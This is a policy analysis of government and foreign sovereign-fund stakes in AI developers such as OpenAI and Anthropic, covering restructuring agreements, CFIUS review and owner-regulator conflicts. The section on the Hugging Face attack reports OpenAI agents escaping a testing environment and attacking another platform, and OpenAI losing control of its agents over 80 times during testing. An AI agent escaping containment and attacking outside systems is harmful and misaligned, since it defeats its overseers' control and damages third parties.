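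Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The group thinks the states have less legal authority than before the restructuring, because the nonprofit no longer manages the business, but may supervise it more actively because of the regular meetings.

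However, the terms have gaps. The rule that directors must consider only the mission does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could easily conflict with the public's. A September 2024 document defines some of the safety committee's powers, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal. The company's own board decides whether its directors are independent. The Foundation's warrant pays out only if the share price rises tenfold, which might give the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution.

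The overlapping boards are the greatest weakness. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to add one more director who would serve only on its board, and Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met that requirement about six weeks early. OpenAI Report Card calls this the bare minimum. It also points to OpenAI leaders' personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, including the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreement.

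Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's firing of Altman in November 2023 is evidence against this, though it was reversed after four days. The states' agreements do not make a board with so many shared members any more likely to try something similar again.

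#### After the Hugging Face attack

The agreements faced a serious test within nine months, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The safety committee's best-known power, halting a model's release, would not have helped, because the agents were running on unreleased experimental models. But the committee was also supposed to oversee safety practices during development, which gave it a chance to prevent the attack.

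California then served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In early November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had also served one.

On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

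The suit rests on laws that would apply to almost any business. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not its charity law. Bonta could have brought such a case against Anthropic, which has made no comparable agreement with the state. Other states have also pressed OpenAI without having such an agreement. Forty-two attorneys general were already investigating its treatment of users in June. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand, joined by 15 states, for answers about the attack.

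The complaint also suggests that California has not learned what it wanted to know from the regular meetings. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the California Department of Justice, it refused to give full details of the incidents. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are true, a government observer in OpenAI's boardroom might also have struggled to get the details, unless the directors had them.

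Bonta's office is supposed to protect the Foundation's charitable assets, but its suit against the Foundation seeks penalties that could reduce them. Any profits OpenAI Group had to give up would also reduce the value of the Foundation's 26% stake. Bonta could limit these losses by asking mainly for changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which would cost the charity less and do more to prevent another attack.

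This oversight would be hard to repeat at other companies. The two states had bargaining power because OpenAI began as a charity and needed to restructure. A charity has never controlled Anthropic. Its outside lawyers wrote in 2023 that the trust's terms could be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who had held enough of its stock for long enough, and they described no similar role for a public official. Google and Meta have no such charity or trust to supervise.

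### The advisory commission's case for nonprofit control

OpenAI had asked a commission of outsiders for advice on its nonprofit before the restructuring was complete. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, led the commission, whose members included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta. They toured California communities and interviewed senior OpenAI engineers but chose not to speak to Altman, to protect their independence. In July 2025 they recommended that a nonprofit keep control because the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation to govern alone, Newsday reported.

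Their argument also counts against government ownership. Zingale said AI was too important to leave to any one sector, including the government. The commission preferred what he called a "common sector," a nonprofit that ordinary people could help run. It wanted communities that AI already affects to have a say in how companies develop the technology, and it urged OpenAI to give the nonprofit substantial money immediately. The nonprofit had reported only $23 million in assets for 2023.

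OpenAI was free to ignore the advice, and it followed the parts that fitted its plans. The Foundation kept control of the company and received shares worth far more than $23 million. But the Foundation's board, which is the commission's common sector in practice, still appoints its own members, and the public cannot choose or remove them. Two of the three people who joined the board in the summer and early fall of 2026 were finance executives.

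### The failed California initiative

A proposed ballot measure would have given California much more power over these companies without making it a shareholder. Alexander Oldham filed it on 1 December 2025, and the state cleared it for signature gathering on 4 February 2026. It needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the November ballot, but it was withdrawn after 22 days, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*.

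The measure would have created a seven-member commission within the state's Department of Justice to supervise large AI developers that were PBCs or nonprofits. Each company would have needed the commission's approval for its plan to deliver the public benefit it had promised, and for any substantial expansion of its AI's capabilities before making it. None of the shareholdings that Altman or Trump has discussed would give a government a comparable veto.

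*A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office's official analysis, describes fines that started at 5% of a company's annual revenue and could reach 100% if the company failed to correct a violation. Executives could have faced fines of up to $10 million per violation and, for willful misconduct such as expanding an AI system without permission, up to five years in prison. A levy of 1% to 2% of each company's California revenue would have paid for the commission. A company with $5 billion of revenue in the state would have owed $50 million to $100 million a year, which alone might have covered the commission's estimated costs.

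The commission would also have held annual public competitions for better ways to keep AI safe and beneficial, and compared the companies' plans. The idea is appealing because a PBC normally judges its own success, and hardly anyone can challenge its assessment.

But the measure would have penalized companies for making a public promise. OpenAI and Anthropic would have risked fines as large as their revenue, while Google and Meta, as conventional corporations, would have been exempt from the commission's oversight. A Delaware PBC can usually drop its status with a majority vote of its shareholders. Anthropic's founders have that majority, and OpenAI could do it with the Foundation's consent. xAI had already given up the status with little public notice. A commission with these powers would have to cover every large developer, whatever its legal form, or companies would have a strong reason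 to abandon their public commitments.

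## Foreign state funds that already own shares

State funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore own shares in leading American AI developers. They bought most of these shares for cash in ordinary funding rounds, alongside private investors, and none has announced a seat on a developer's board.

| Fund | State | Known investments | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each in 2026 and earlier | Gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic |
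| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 | More than $4.5 billion, about 1% of Anthropic |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic in the same three rounds, and xAI | Not public |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic in May 2026 | Not public |

### How much the funds own

GIC's stake is the easiest to measure. GIC (2026) announced in February that it had led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round, which valued the company at $380 billion. It had also joined a $13 billion round the previous September. GIC (2026) also published the investor list for the $65 billion round in May, which names GIC as a co-leader and MGX and Temasek as significant investors. Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, puts GIC's total investment at more than $4.5 billion and its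 stake after the IPO at about 1%. At the first-day closing price, that stake was worth about $17.5 billion, nearly four times what GIC had paid.

Qatar's fund joined the same three rounds, according to Zawya, but has not said how much it put in.

MGX has invested in more of the industry. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes that Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched MGX in 2024, and that its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). MGX invests outside money as well as the state's. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reports that outside investors supplied close to $50 billion for one fund, so some of MGX's profits may go to them.

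*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson put MGX's paper gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion at the close of the first day of trading. The stake itself must be worth more than that, or over 1.1% of the company, so MGX probably owns more of Anthropic than GIC does.

Most of that gain must come from shares MGX got cheaply. Two days before the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $900 million invested at the $380 billion valuation would have gained only about $3.2 billion by November. To make the rest on shares from the May round, MGX would have had to buy almost a third of the round.

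A likely source of cheaper shares is the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, an early investor in Anthropic. In March 2024, a company owned by Mubadala agreed to buy about $500 million of FTX's Anthropic stock. If those shares later went to MGX, they could account for much of the gain. In any case, Abu Dhabi's state fund had bought into Anthropic more than a year before Anthropic decided to seek money from the Gulf.

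MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in early 2026, its fifth follow-on investment in the company. It also joined a $20 billion round at xAI, which named Qatar's fund as another investor. MGX's percentage stakes in OpenAI and in xAI, now part of SpaceX, are not public.

### Votes, seats and information

It is not clear which class of Anthropic stock each fund holds, but the class makes little difference to the fund's power. GIC's 1% stake carries about 0.7% of the general vote if it is all Class A, and none if it is all Class N. Varghese cites a Bloomberg report that MGX bought more shares in the IPO, which offered only Class A, so MGX has at least a few votes.

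The size of an investment did not decide who got a board seat. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list, records that the venture firm Spark Capital gained representation on Anthropic's board after leading a $450 million round in 2023. GIC led a round more than 60 times as large in 2026, but the list includes no board seat for it. Spark invested when Anthropic was small and needed the money more. By 2026 investors were competing to get in, so Anthropic didn't have to offer them much beyond shares.

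Large investors in private companies often negotiate for regular financial reports, and the state funds may have done so. In October 2026, before Anthropic had sold any shares to the public, MGX's directors discussed revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. This shows they follow the companies' finances, but not that they see unreleased models or safety tests. Rights to private financial reports usually end when a company lists, because it then has to publish its accounts.

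### Why foreign-investment review favors passive stakes

US law gives a foreign fund a good reason not to ask for a board seat. CFIUS, the committee that reviewed the US Steel purchase, can examine any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. A purchase of 10% or less of the votes normally falls outside that power if the buyer plans only to hold the shares passively.

Congress extended the committee's reach in 2018 to smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic probably qualify, if only because they hold personal data about millions of people. At such a company, CFIUS can review a foreign investment of any size if the investor gets one of the following:

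- access to technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's place, or the right to nominate someone for either
- a part in important decisions about the technology or data, other than by voting shares.

Financial results do not count as technical information. A state fund could therefore buy 1% of Anthropic for $17.5 billion, receive quarterly accounts and vote its shares, and CFIUS normally could not review the purchase. If the same fund bought 0.01% for $175 million and could send an observer to board meetings, CFIUS could review it. The rule exempts some investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but not those from the Gulf or Singapore.

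A full review can take 90 days or more, and the committee can recommend that the president block the deal. Some investors must also file with CFIUS before they close, particularly if the company would need a license to export some of its technology to them. A developer raising $30 billion from dozens of investors would not want to wait for one investor's review. The fund gives up little by staying passive, since 1% of the votes would not elect a director.

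The Trump administration's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 welcomed passive investment from all foreign investors, which it described as stakes that carry no board rights, managerial influence or non-public access to technology.

### Anthropic's decision to take Gulf money

In 2024 Anthropic refused money from Saudi Arabia, although the law allowed it to accept. Then in July 2025 Dario Amodei told staff on Slack that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED published the message in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*.

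Amodei's main reason was competition. Amodei argued that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to keep building the most advanced models. Amodei conceded that the investment would probably enrich "dictators" and was "not thrilled about it," but thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult rule for a business to follow. Amodei also wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position," according to The American Bazaar.

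According to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, Amodei proposed limiting Gulf investments to narrow, purely financial deals that would give investors no leverage over the technology. He still opposed putting very large AI data centers in the Gulf, because a government with the hardware on its territory could use it for military power or to pressure democracies.

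These limits closely match what CFIUS treats as passive, so outsiders can't easily tell how much they reflect Anthropic's principles and how much they reflect its lawyers' wish to avoid a review.

Critics mostly accused Amodei of hypocrisy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the memo with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted it with Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first. The criticism returned in 2026, when Anthropic published a policy paper urging the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, objected that the paper discussed China at length but did not mention that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy,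 owned part of the company.

The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair. Someone can consistently accept an authoritarian state's money while objecting to giving it control of AI. But that distinction is weaker when the investment does this well, because Abu Dhabi could sell its Anthropic shares and spend the $20 billion gain on its own data centers, which is close to what Amodei wanted to prevent.

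With hindsight, Anthropic could probably also have done without the Gulf funds' money. It raised $108 billion in the three rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, and GIC, a non-Gulf fund that co-led two of them, supplied about 4% of that. MGX and Qatar's fund may have invested more than reported, though, and Amodei could not have known in July 2025 that private investors would soon put in so much.

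### Later funding, data centers and chips

In his memo, Amodei also described how a passive investor could gain influence. A company that hopes for a fund's money in the next round may hesitate to refuse the fund something else now, even if nobody makes a threat. Amodei called this "soft power." He proposed seeing how much money Anthropic could get without conditions and holding firm if investors asked for more.

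That kind of pressure on Anthropic has probably weakened since the IPO. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the accompanying private sale, and it can now sell new shares to anyone. GIC says it will remain an investor. In *‘IPO and beyond’* (2026), Chong reports GIC's claim that it provides more than capital, using its worldwide network to help Anthropic expand. Such help could make Anthropic's managers more willing to listen to GIC, but many investors offer similar help.

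OpenAI is more exposed because it is still private and loses money. In October 2026 it was seeking $30 billion from investors including MGX and the asset manager BlackRock, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 later reported, in *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者* (2026), that OpenAI had cut its target by at least a third and lowered the valuation it wanted from as much as $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion. A group of UAE investors that included MGX had promised billions of dollars and was set to be the largest investor in the round.

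At about the same time, Sam Altman was in Abu Dhabi announcing a plan with senior UAE officials to use OpenAI's technology in energy production. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a series of agreements there, some for public services. The timing does not show that the investment depended on the agreements, since OpenAI sells its products to many governments and an oil producer has obvious uses for them. But Abu Dhabi is now a large customer as well as a shareholder, and OpenAI would have to consider both roles before refusing a request from it.

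Data centers may matter more than either. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a large data center in Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI and its partner Oracle to operate. MGX was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project in the United States. The National (2026) describes MGX's part in the purchase of Aligned Data Centres, an American operator, for about $40 billion.

If MGX became unhappy with OpenAI and sold its shares, OpenAI would lose no cash and its models would keep running, whereas a data center's owner or host government could stop the models there by cutting off the power. A contract can forbid this, but OpenAI might have trouble enforcing it against a state on that state's own territory. A data center in Texas with an Abu Dhabi investor is much less of a risk, because American courts and regulators could intervene.

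The Gulf states also depend on the United States, because their data centers need advanced American chips and the US government decides whether to license their export. Abu Dhabi would risk its chip supply if it used its position against an American developer in a way that the US government disliked. But because it holds stakes in three competitors, it can put its next investment into whichever company treats it best. No public evidence shows that any of these funds has changed how a developer trains or releases a model, though a private conversation would leave little evidence.

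### How an American stake would differ

GIC's investment shows that a government can profit from Anthropic without a donation, a special tax or a board seat. An American fund that had invested $4.5 billion on the same terms would also have ended up with about 1% of the company. The United States lacked a fund with the money and legal authority to buy.

Singapore can also spend its gains without selling its Anthropic shares. Its government may spend up to half of the long-term real return it expects on the investments of GIC, Temasek and its central bank. The rule covers the whole portfolio, so it doesn't matter that Anthropic pays no dividend. A fund that held only AI shares could not safely copy it. GIC's paper gain is about $2,100 for each of Singapore's six million residents, compared with the $441 per American that 5% of both OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth. Most of the difference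 is due to Singapore's small population.

The US government would have more power as a shareholder than the foreign funds do. The funds are passive partly because taking a board seat could lead to a CFIUS review. CFIUS does not review purchases by the US government, so American officials could ask for a director, an observer or technical briefings without that risk. They could also delay the release of a company's models while they asked, which neither Singapore nor Abu Dhabi can do. Anthropic could turn down a foreign fund's request and look for another investor, but it would remain under the US government's authority unless it left the country.

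## When the government is both owner and regulator

The US government already regulates AI developers, so owning shares in them would give it two interests that can conflict. Suppose OpenAI has finished a profitable model that might also help people build weapons. The government would gain as an owner from a quick release, but as a regulator it may need to delay the release until someone has tested the model properly. Ordering a delay would lower OpenAI's expected profits and, with them, the value of the government's own shares.

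The government's loss would depend on the size of its stake. If the delay reduced OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value by 4%, a 5% stake would lose $2.5 billion in value and a 50% stake would lose $25 billion.

The government already has a financial interest in these companies' profits through the corporate tax, and a 5% stake would add only modestly to it. But a stake would make losses easier to see, because a share price can fall within minutes of an official delaying a model, while nobody sees the effect on future tax revenue that day. If the stake's returns went to households, voters would notice the losses too.

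Supporters of public stakes have several safeguards to offer, and each one deals with only part of the problem.

| Safeguard | Conflict it removes or reduces | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares, or a promise to vote with the board | Control through votes and directors | The financial interest, and private pressure from officials |
| Equal stakes in all developers | Favoring one large developer over another | Favoring large developers over newcomers, and profit over safety |
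| An independent manager | Officials using votes or share sales as a threat | The public purse still gains when the shares rise |
| Published votes | Secret favors in shareholder votes | Phone calls, and anything settled without a vote |
| The Sanders bill's no-bailout clause | Rescues paid for by the fund | Rescues paid for with other public money |
| The Treasury's General Motors rules | Officials running the company day to day | Conditions set in advance, and pressure from Congress |

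### Weaker safety enforcement

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, told NOTUS that a government with shares might become "less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules" because those rules could reduce the value of its investment. Some evidence for this comes from pollution law, where public and private facilities do the same work under the same rules.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It adjusted for differences such as state, year, earlier violations and local incomes.

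| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean-air rule | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any formal or informal punishment for a clean-air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
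| Fine for a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Konisky and Teodoro found that public facilities broke the rules more often than private ones, and that those that violated clean-air rules were less likely to pay a fine. But only one of their three results on punishment was statistically significant. When they widened the clean-air sample to every type of large facility, the difference in compliance was no longer significant.

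*How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a later University of Kansas study of water pollution by Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson, found a more mixed pattern. It used monthly records from 1997 to 2016 for 728 private and 1,787 government facilities in six states. Municipal sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities but also faced enforcement more often, so regulators are evidently not always lenient with public owners. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, got less attention from regulators and had fewer discharge violations. Punishing a government facility reduced its later violations, while punishing a private one had no measurable effect.

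A partly state-owned AI developer would share only some of the features that Konisky and Teodoro use to explain their results. A city water utility often needs politicians' approval to raise the money for compliance, whereas OpenAI can raise its prices without that approval. A fine on the utility also falls on the people the regulator is trying to protect. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, the public would bear only $50 million of a $1 billion fine, but with a 50% stake the public would bear $500 million.

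Political allies can also help a government-owned company avoid regulation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, and Congress then exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act. An AI company that paid every household a dividend might gain similar support in Congress.

Neither study tests the AI case directly. Most of the facilities were entirely publicly owned, and their regulators usually didn't own them. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency doesn't profit when a city's water plant spends less on testing.

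The administration's recent deals are closer to the AI case, though they are only anecdotal evidence. Tierney (2025) points out in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* that the Intel purchase turned conditional grants into unconditional, permanent capital. The government therefore lost some of its power to supervise how Intel used public money just as it became Intel's largest shareholder.

The federal government's agreement with the nuclear reactor maker Westinghouse raises the safety problem more plainly. Wessner and Tutino report in *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* that the administration will help with financing, land and permits, and will "reduce regulatory challenges." The government also wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, so it might have promised this even without a financial interest in the company.

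### Favors for one company and harm to its rivals

The American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's board seats to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to gain an advantage in winning federal contracts. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute raised a related objection, telling NOTUS that the government keeps picking preferred companies.

Intel is the best place to look for such favors. In 2025, the Cato Institute's *Intel Again Unfortunately* warned that Intel's competitors could get worse treatment in contracts, subsidies, tariffs and regulatory approvals. *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome 2026) reviewed what had happened since.

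Most of the evidence concerns Intel's potential customers. Apple's Tim Cook visited the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, and Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Intel make Apple's chips. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel, which was still unconfirmed in August 2026. Nvidia and SpaceX have also announced arrangements with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure. If Apple does move orders to Intel, they will probably come at the expense of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Apple's most advanced chips.

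It is less clear that owning the shares caused this. Cook's best-known White House visit that month was on 6 August, more than two weeks before the Intel purchase, so officials may have been promoting Intel before the government owned any of it. The same doubt applies to L3Harris, a defense contractor. The Pentagon invested $1 billion in its rocket-motor business, and three months later L3Harris won two agreements it called its largest to date. But the Pentagon invested because it wanted more rocket motors, so it would probably have ordered some anyway.

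Lincicome's argument about rivals mainly concerns investors, who may see a company without government backing as riskier and charge it more for capital. He gives no example of officials punishing one of Intel's competitors. Cato calculates that Intel would be worth $268 billion less if its shares had only kept pace with the chip industry. Lincicome accepts that some of the difference reflects Intel's own recovery, and comparing one company with an industry average can't show how much.

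Officials may also favor companies for personal reasons. Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm backs Vulcan Elements, which has received Pentagon support, and the president has disclosed trades in Intel shares. The Sanders bill would bar commissioners, their spouses and their dependents from owning AI shares, but not the president, the cabinet or anyone's adult children.

#### Equal stakes in every developer

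Both Altman's 5% proposal and the Sanders bill would spread the government's shares across the leading developers, giving it less reason to favor one of them. Suppose a three-month delay costs Anthropic $6 billion. OpenAI gains $4 billion of that from customers who switch, and the other $2 billion is lost because the remaining customers wait. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI alone would gain $200 million from delaying Anthropic's model. If it owned 5% of both companies, it would also lose $300 million on Anthropic, so the delay would leave it $100 million worse off.

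The government would still lose $100 million overall, and delaying both companies would cost it more. Equal stakes therefore give the government a reason to regulate the whole industry leniently.

They also do little for newcomers. The Sanders bill covers only companies with more than $200 million of AI revenue, so the government would own half of OpenAI and none of a start-up trying to undercut it. Licensing rules that only large companies could afford would raise the value of the fund. The bill requires the commission to promote fair competition, but only "among applicable AI companies," meaning those the tax covers. Sanders could easily extend that duty to their smaller competitors.

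### Expected bailouts

The Washington Examiner's *Trump has no business taking a stake in Intel* argued that a company with the government as a shareholder becomes too big to fail. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the Sanders bill would give the government similar incentives to keep AI companies from failing. If lenders expect a rescue, they will charge less for loans, and the company can take larger risks at the taxpayers' expense. An interest rate one percentage point lower on $100 billion of debt would save the company $1 billion a year.

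The government owned no part of AIG or General Motors when it first stepped in during the rescues of 2008 and 2009. It acted because it feared what their failure would do to the rest of the economy, which suggests that ownership is not the main cause of bailouts. OpenAI has committed so much money to chips and data centers that, if it were failing, its suppliers and their lenders would probably ask for a rescue whether or not the government owned shares.

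A large stake would add to the temptation, however. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, a stake worth $62.5 billion in November, spending $200 billion to save the company could not pay for itself by restoring the stake's value. If the government owned half, worth $625 billion at the same valuation, the same rescue could look like a good investment.

The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by barring the fund from helping an insolvent AI company or spending money to keep a company from failing. But the clause covers only "amounts in the Fund." Congress could still appropriate other money, and an agency could sign a generous contract with the company. The Federal Reserve could also lend, although since 2010 it has had to open its emergency lending to a broad group of borrowers.

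The fund would be poorly placed to rescue a company anyway, because it would own little except AI shares and would lose much of its value in the same crash that made a rescue necessary. A ban on all federal aid to covered companies would be more useful, though lenders would know that Congress could repeal it in an emergency. The government's directors would also have a duty to promote "financial solvency," which would give them a reason to seek help elsewhere.

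### Political control, with and without shares

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries that a government with shares will have too much influence over AI, not that it will regulate too gently. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that Sacks thinks nationalization would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun. He thinks officials could use AI to watch Americans, rewrite history and make access to services depend on approved behavior. The American Action Forum has a milder fear, that private directors might change their votes for fear of government retribution.

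The government put heavy pressure on AI developers in 2026 without owning shares in them. A June executive order called for a framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but said it imposed no licensing requirement. After that summer's export controls on Anthropic's models and the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, however, Lawfare's analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

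The Pentagon had a separate dispute with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work.

In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic requested a new hearing. In mid-November the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in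 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood.

A 5% stake would add very little to the formal power the government already has as a regulator. It would give the government a financial reason not to use that power, since every 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost it about $875 million at the first-day closing price. Such restraint would be harmful when officials are right to stop a dangerous model, but useful when they want to punish a company for its opinions. A developer that fears arbitrary treatment might reasonably see a 5% government stake as a kind of insurance.

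Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance are company policy, so a government that controlled the board could drop them without any designation from the Pentagon. Anthropic was able to sue because the government had acted against it openly. If government directors persuaded the board to accept the Pentagon's terms, the decision would be the company's own, and there would be no order to challenge. The government propaganda Sacks fears would also require control of the board, because a 5% shareholder could not make OpenAI rewrite ChatGPT's answers.

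### The case for using the votes

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, think control is the main reason for the government to own shares. They expect AI shares to bring in only tens of billions of dollars a year. They want to give a say to voters, who can't currently elect OpenAI's board or decide whether chatbots should put accuracy ahead of keeping users engaged. Public directors could stop managers from flooding the internet with misleading AI content, or insist that data centers use renewable power.

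They also argue that shares work faster than regulation. Officials took two years to commit the money in a climate fund that Congress created under President Joe Biden, and Trump shut the program down before the recipients had the money. The government's golden share changed US Steel's plans for its Granite City plant within months.

If they are right, the government's roles as owner and regulator might sometimes not conflict. A government that would vote for a safety delay as a shareholder has no reason to resist one as a regulator. But this works only if the officials who control the votes care more about safety than about money or politics. Wilkins and Tucker admit that these officials may not. A centrist government might never oppose management, and a Trump-aligned one might push boards to enrich the president's family. They propose that Congress oversee the government's votes as it oversees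 regulations.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund votes to limit executive pay and has instructions to push more than 7,000 companies toward net-zero emissions by 2050. However, the fund invests only outside Norway, so the Norwegian government seldom regulates the companies it invests in. The oil company Equinor is a better comparison, because Norway both regulates it and owns most of it. The trade ministry manages the state's shares, and the energy ministry oversees the oil industry.

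### The General Motors rules

The United States has tried a more cautious approach. When the Treasury was about to take roughly 60% of General Motors, it published four rules in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring* (2009):

- sell the shares as soon as practicable
- set any conditions before the investment, not afterwards
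- leave daily operations to the company, and put no government employees on its board
- vote only on core matters, such as the choice of directors and major transactions.

The GAO reported that the administration also applied these principles to AIG, Citigroup and Chrysler.

The second rule still allowed considerable political influence. Under the restructuring plan, General Motors would close 11 plants and idle three more. It also promised to build a small car in an idle unionized factory, which would help raise the American-made share of its US sales from about 66% to more than 70%. Regulators had also been influencing companies. Appelbaum and Whoriskey reported in *As Overseer and Owner, U.S. Aims For Balance* that Citigroup appointed a new chairman and added four former finance executives to its board at regulators' urging.

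The rules did not restrain Congress either. In June 2009, Representative Barney Frank persuaded General Motors to postpone closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. That December, Congress let car dealers use arbitration to challenge decisions by General Motors and Chrysler to drop them. Wilkins and Tucker's plan for more congressional oversight could give legislators many more chances to ask for this kind of help.

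General Motors is also a test of whether the government protects its own company from safety rules. In 2010, when the Treasury was the company's largest shareholder, the federal auto safety agency decided not to open a formal investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate in some GM cars. Faulty ignition switches had caused the failures, and General Motors did not begin recalling the cars until 2014. The company's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

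The agency had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any shares, which makes favoritism a less likely explanation. The agency also fined Toyota, a major competitor, $16.4 million in 2010 for reporting a defect too slowly. But Toyota later admitted misleading customers about safety, so the fine is weak evidence of bias.

The rules would be hard to apply to most of the AI proposals. A fund that pays dividends for decades can't sell its shares as soon as practicable. Directors appointed under the Sanders bill would be there to change company policy, which conflicts with the hands-off rule. The current administration has already abandoned the ban on government employees serving as directors at US Steel, where a Commerce Department lawyer is on the board. Lincicome wants Congress to return to the first rule by setting firm terms for selling the government's holdings. A defense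 policy bill pending in August would instead have expressly authorized the Pentagon to buy stakes, with some restrictions.

### Keeping the two roles apart

Non-voting shares would prevent the government from electing directors or voting out a chief executive, but they would not stop private pressure like Lutnick's reported calls on Intel's behalf.

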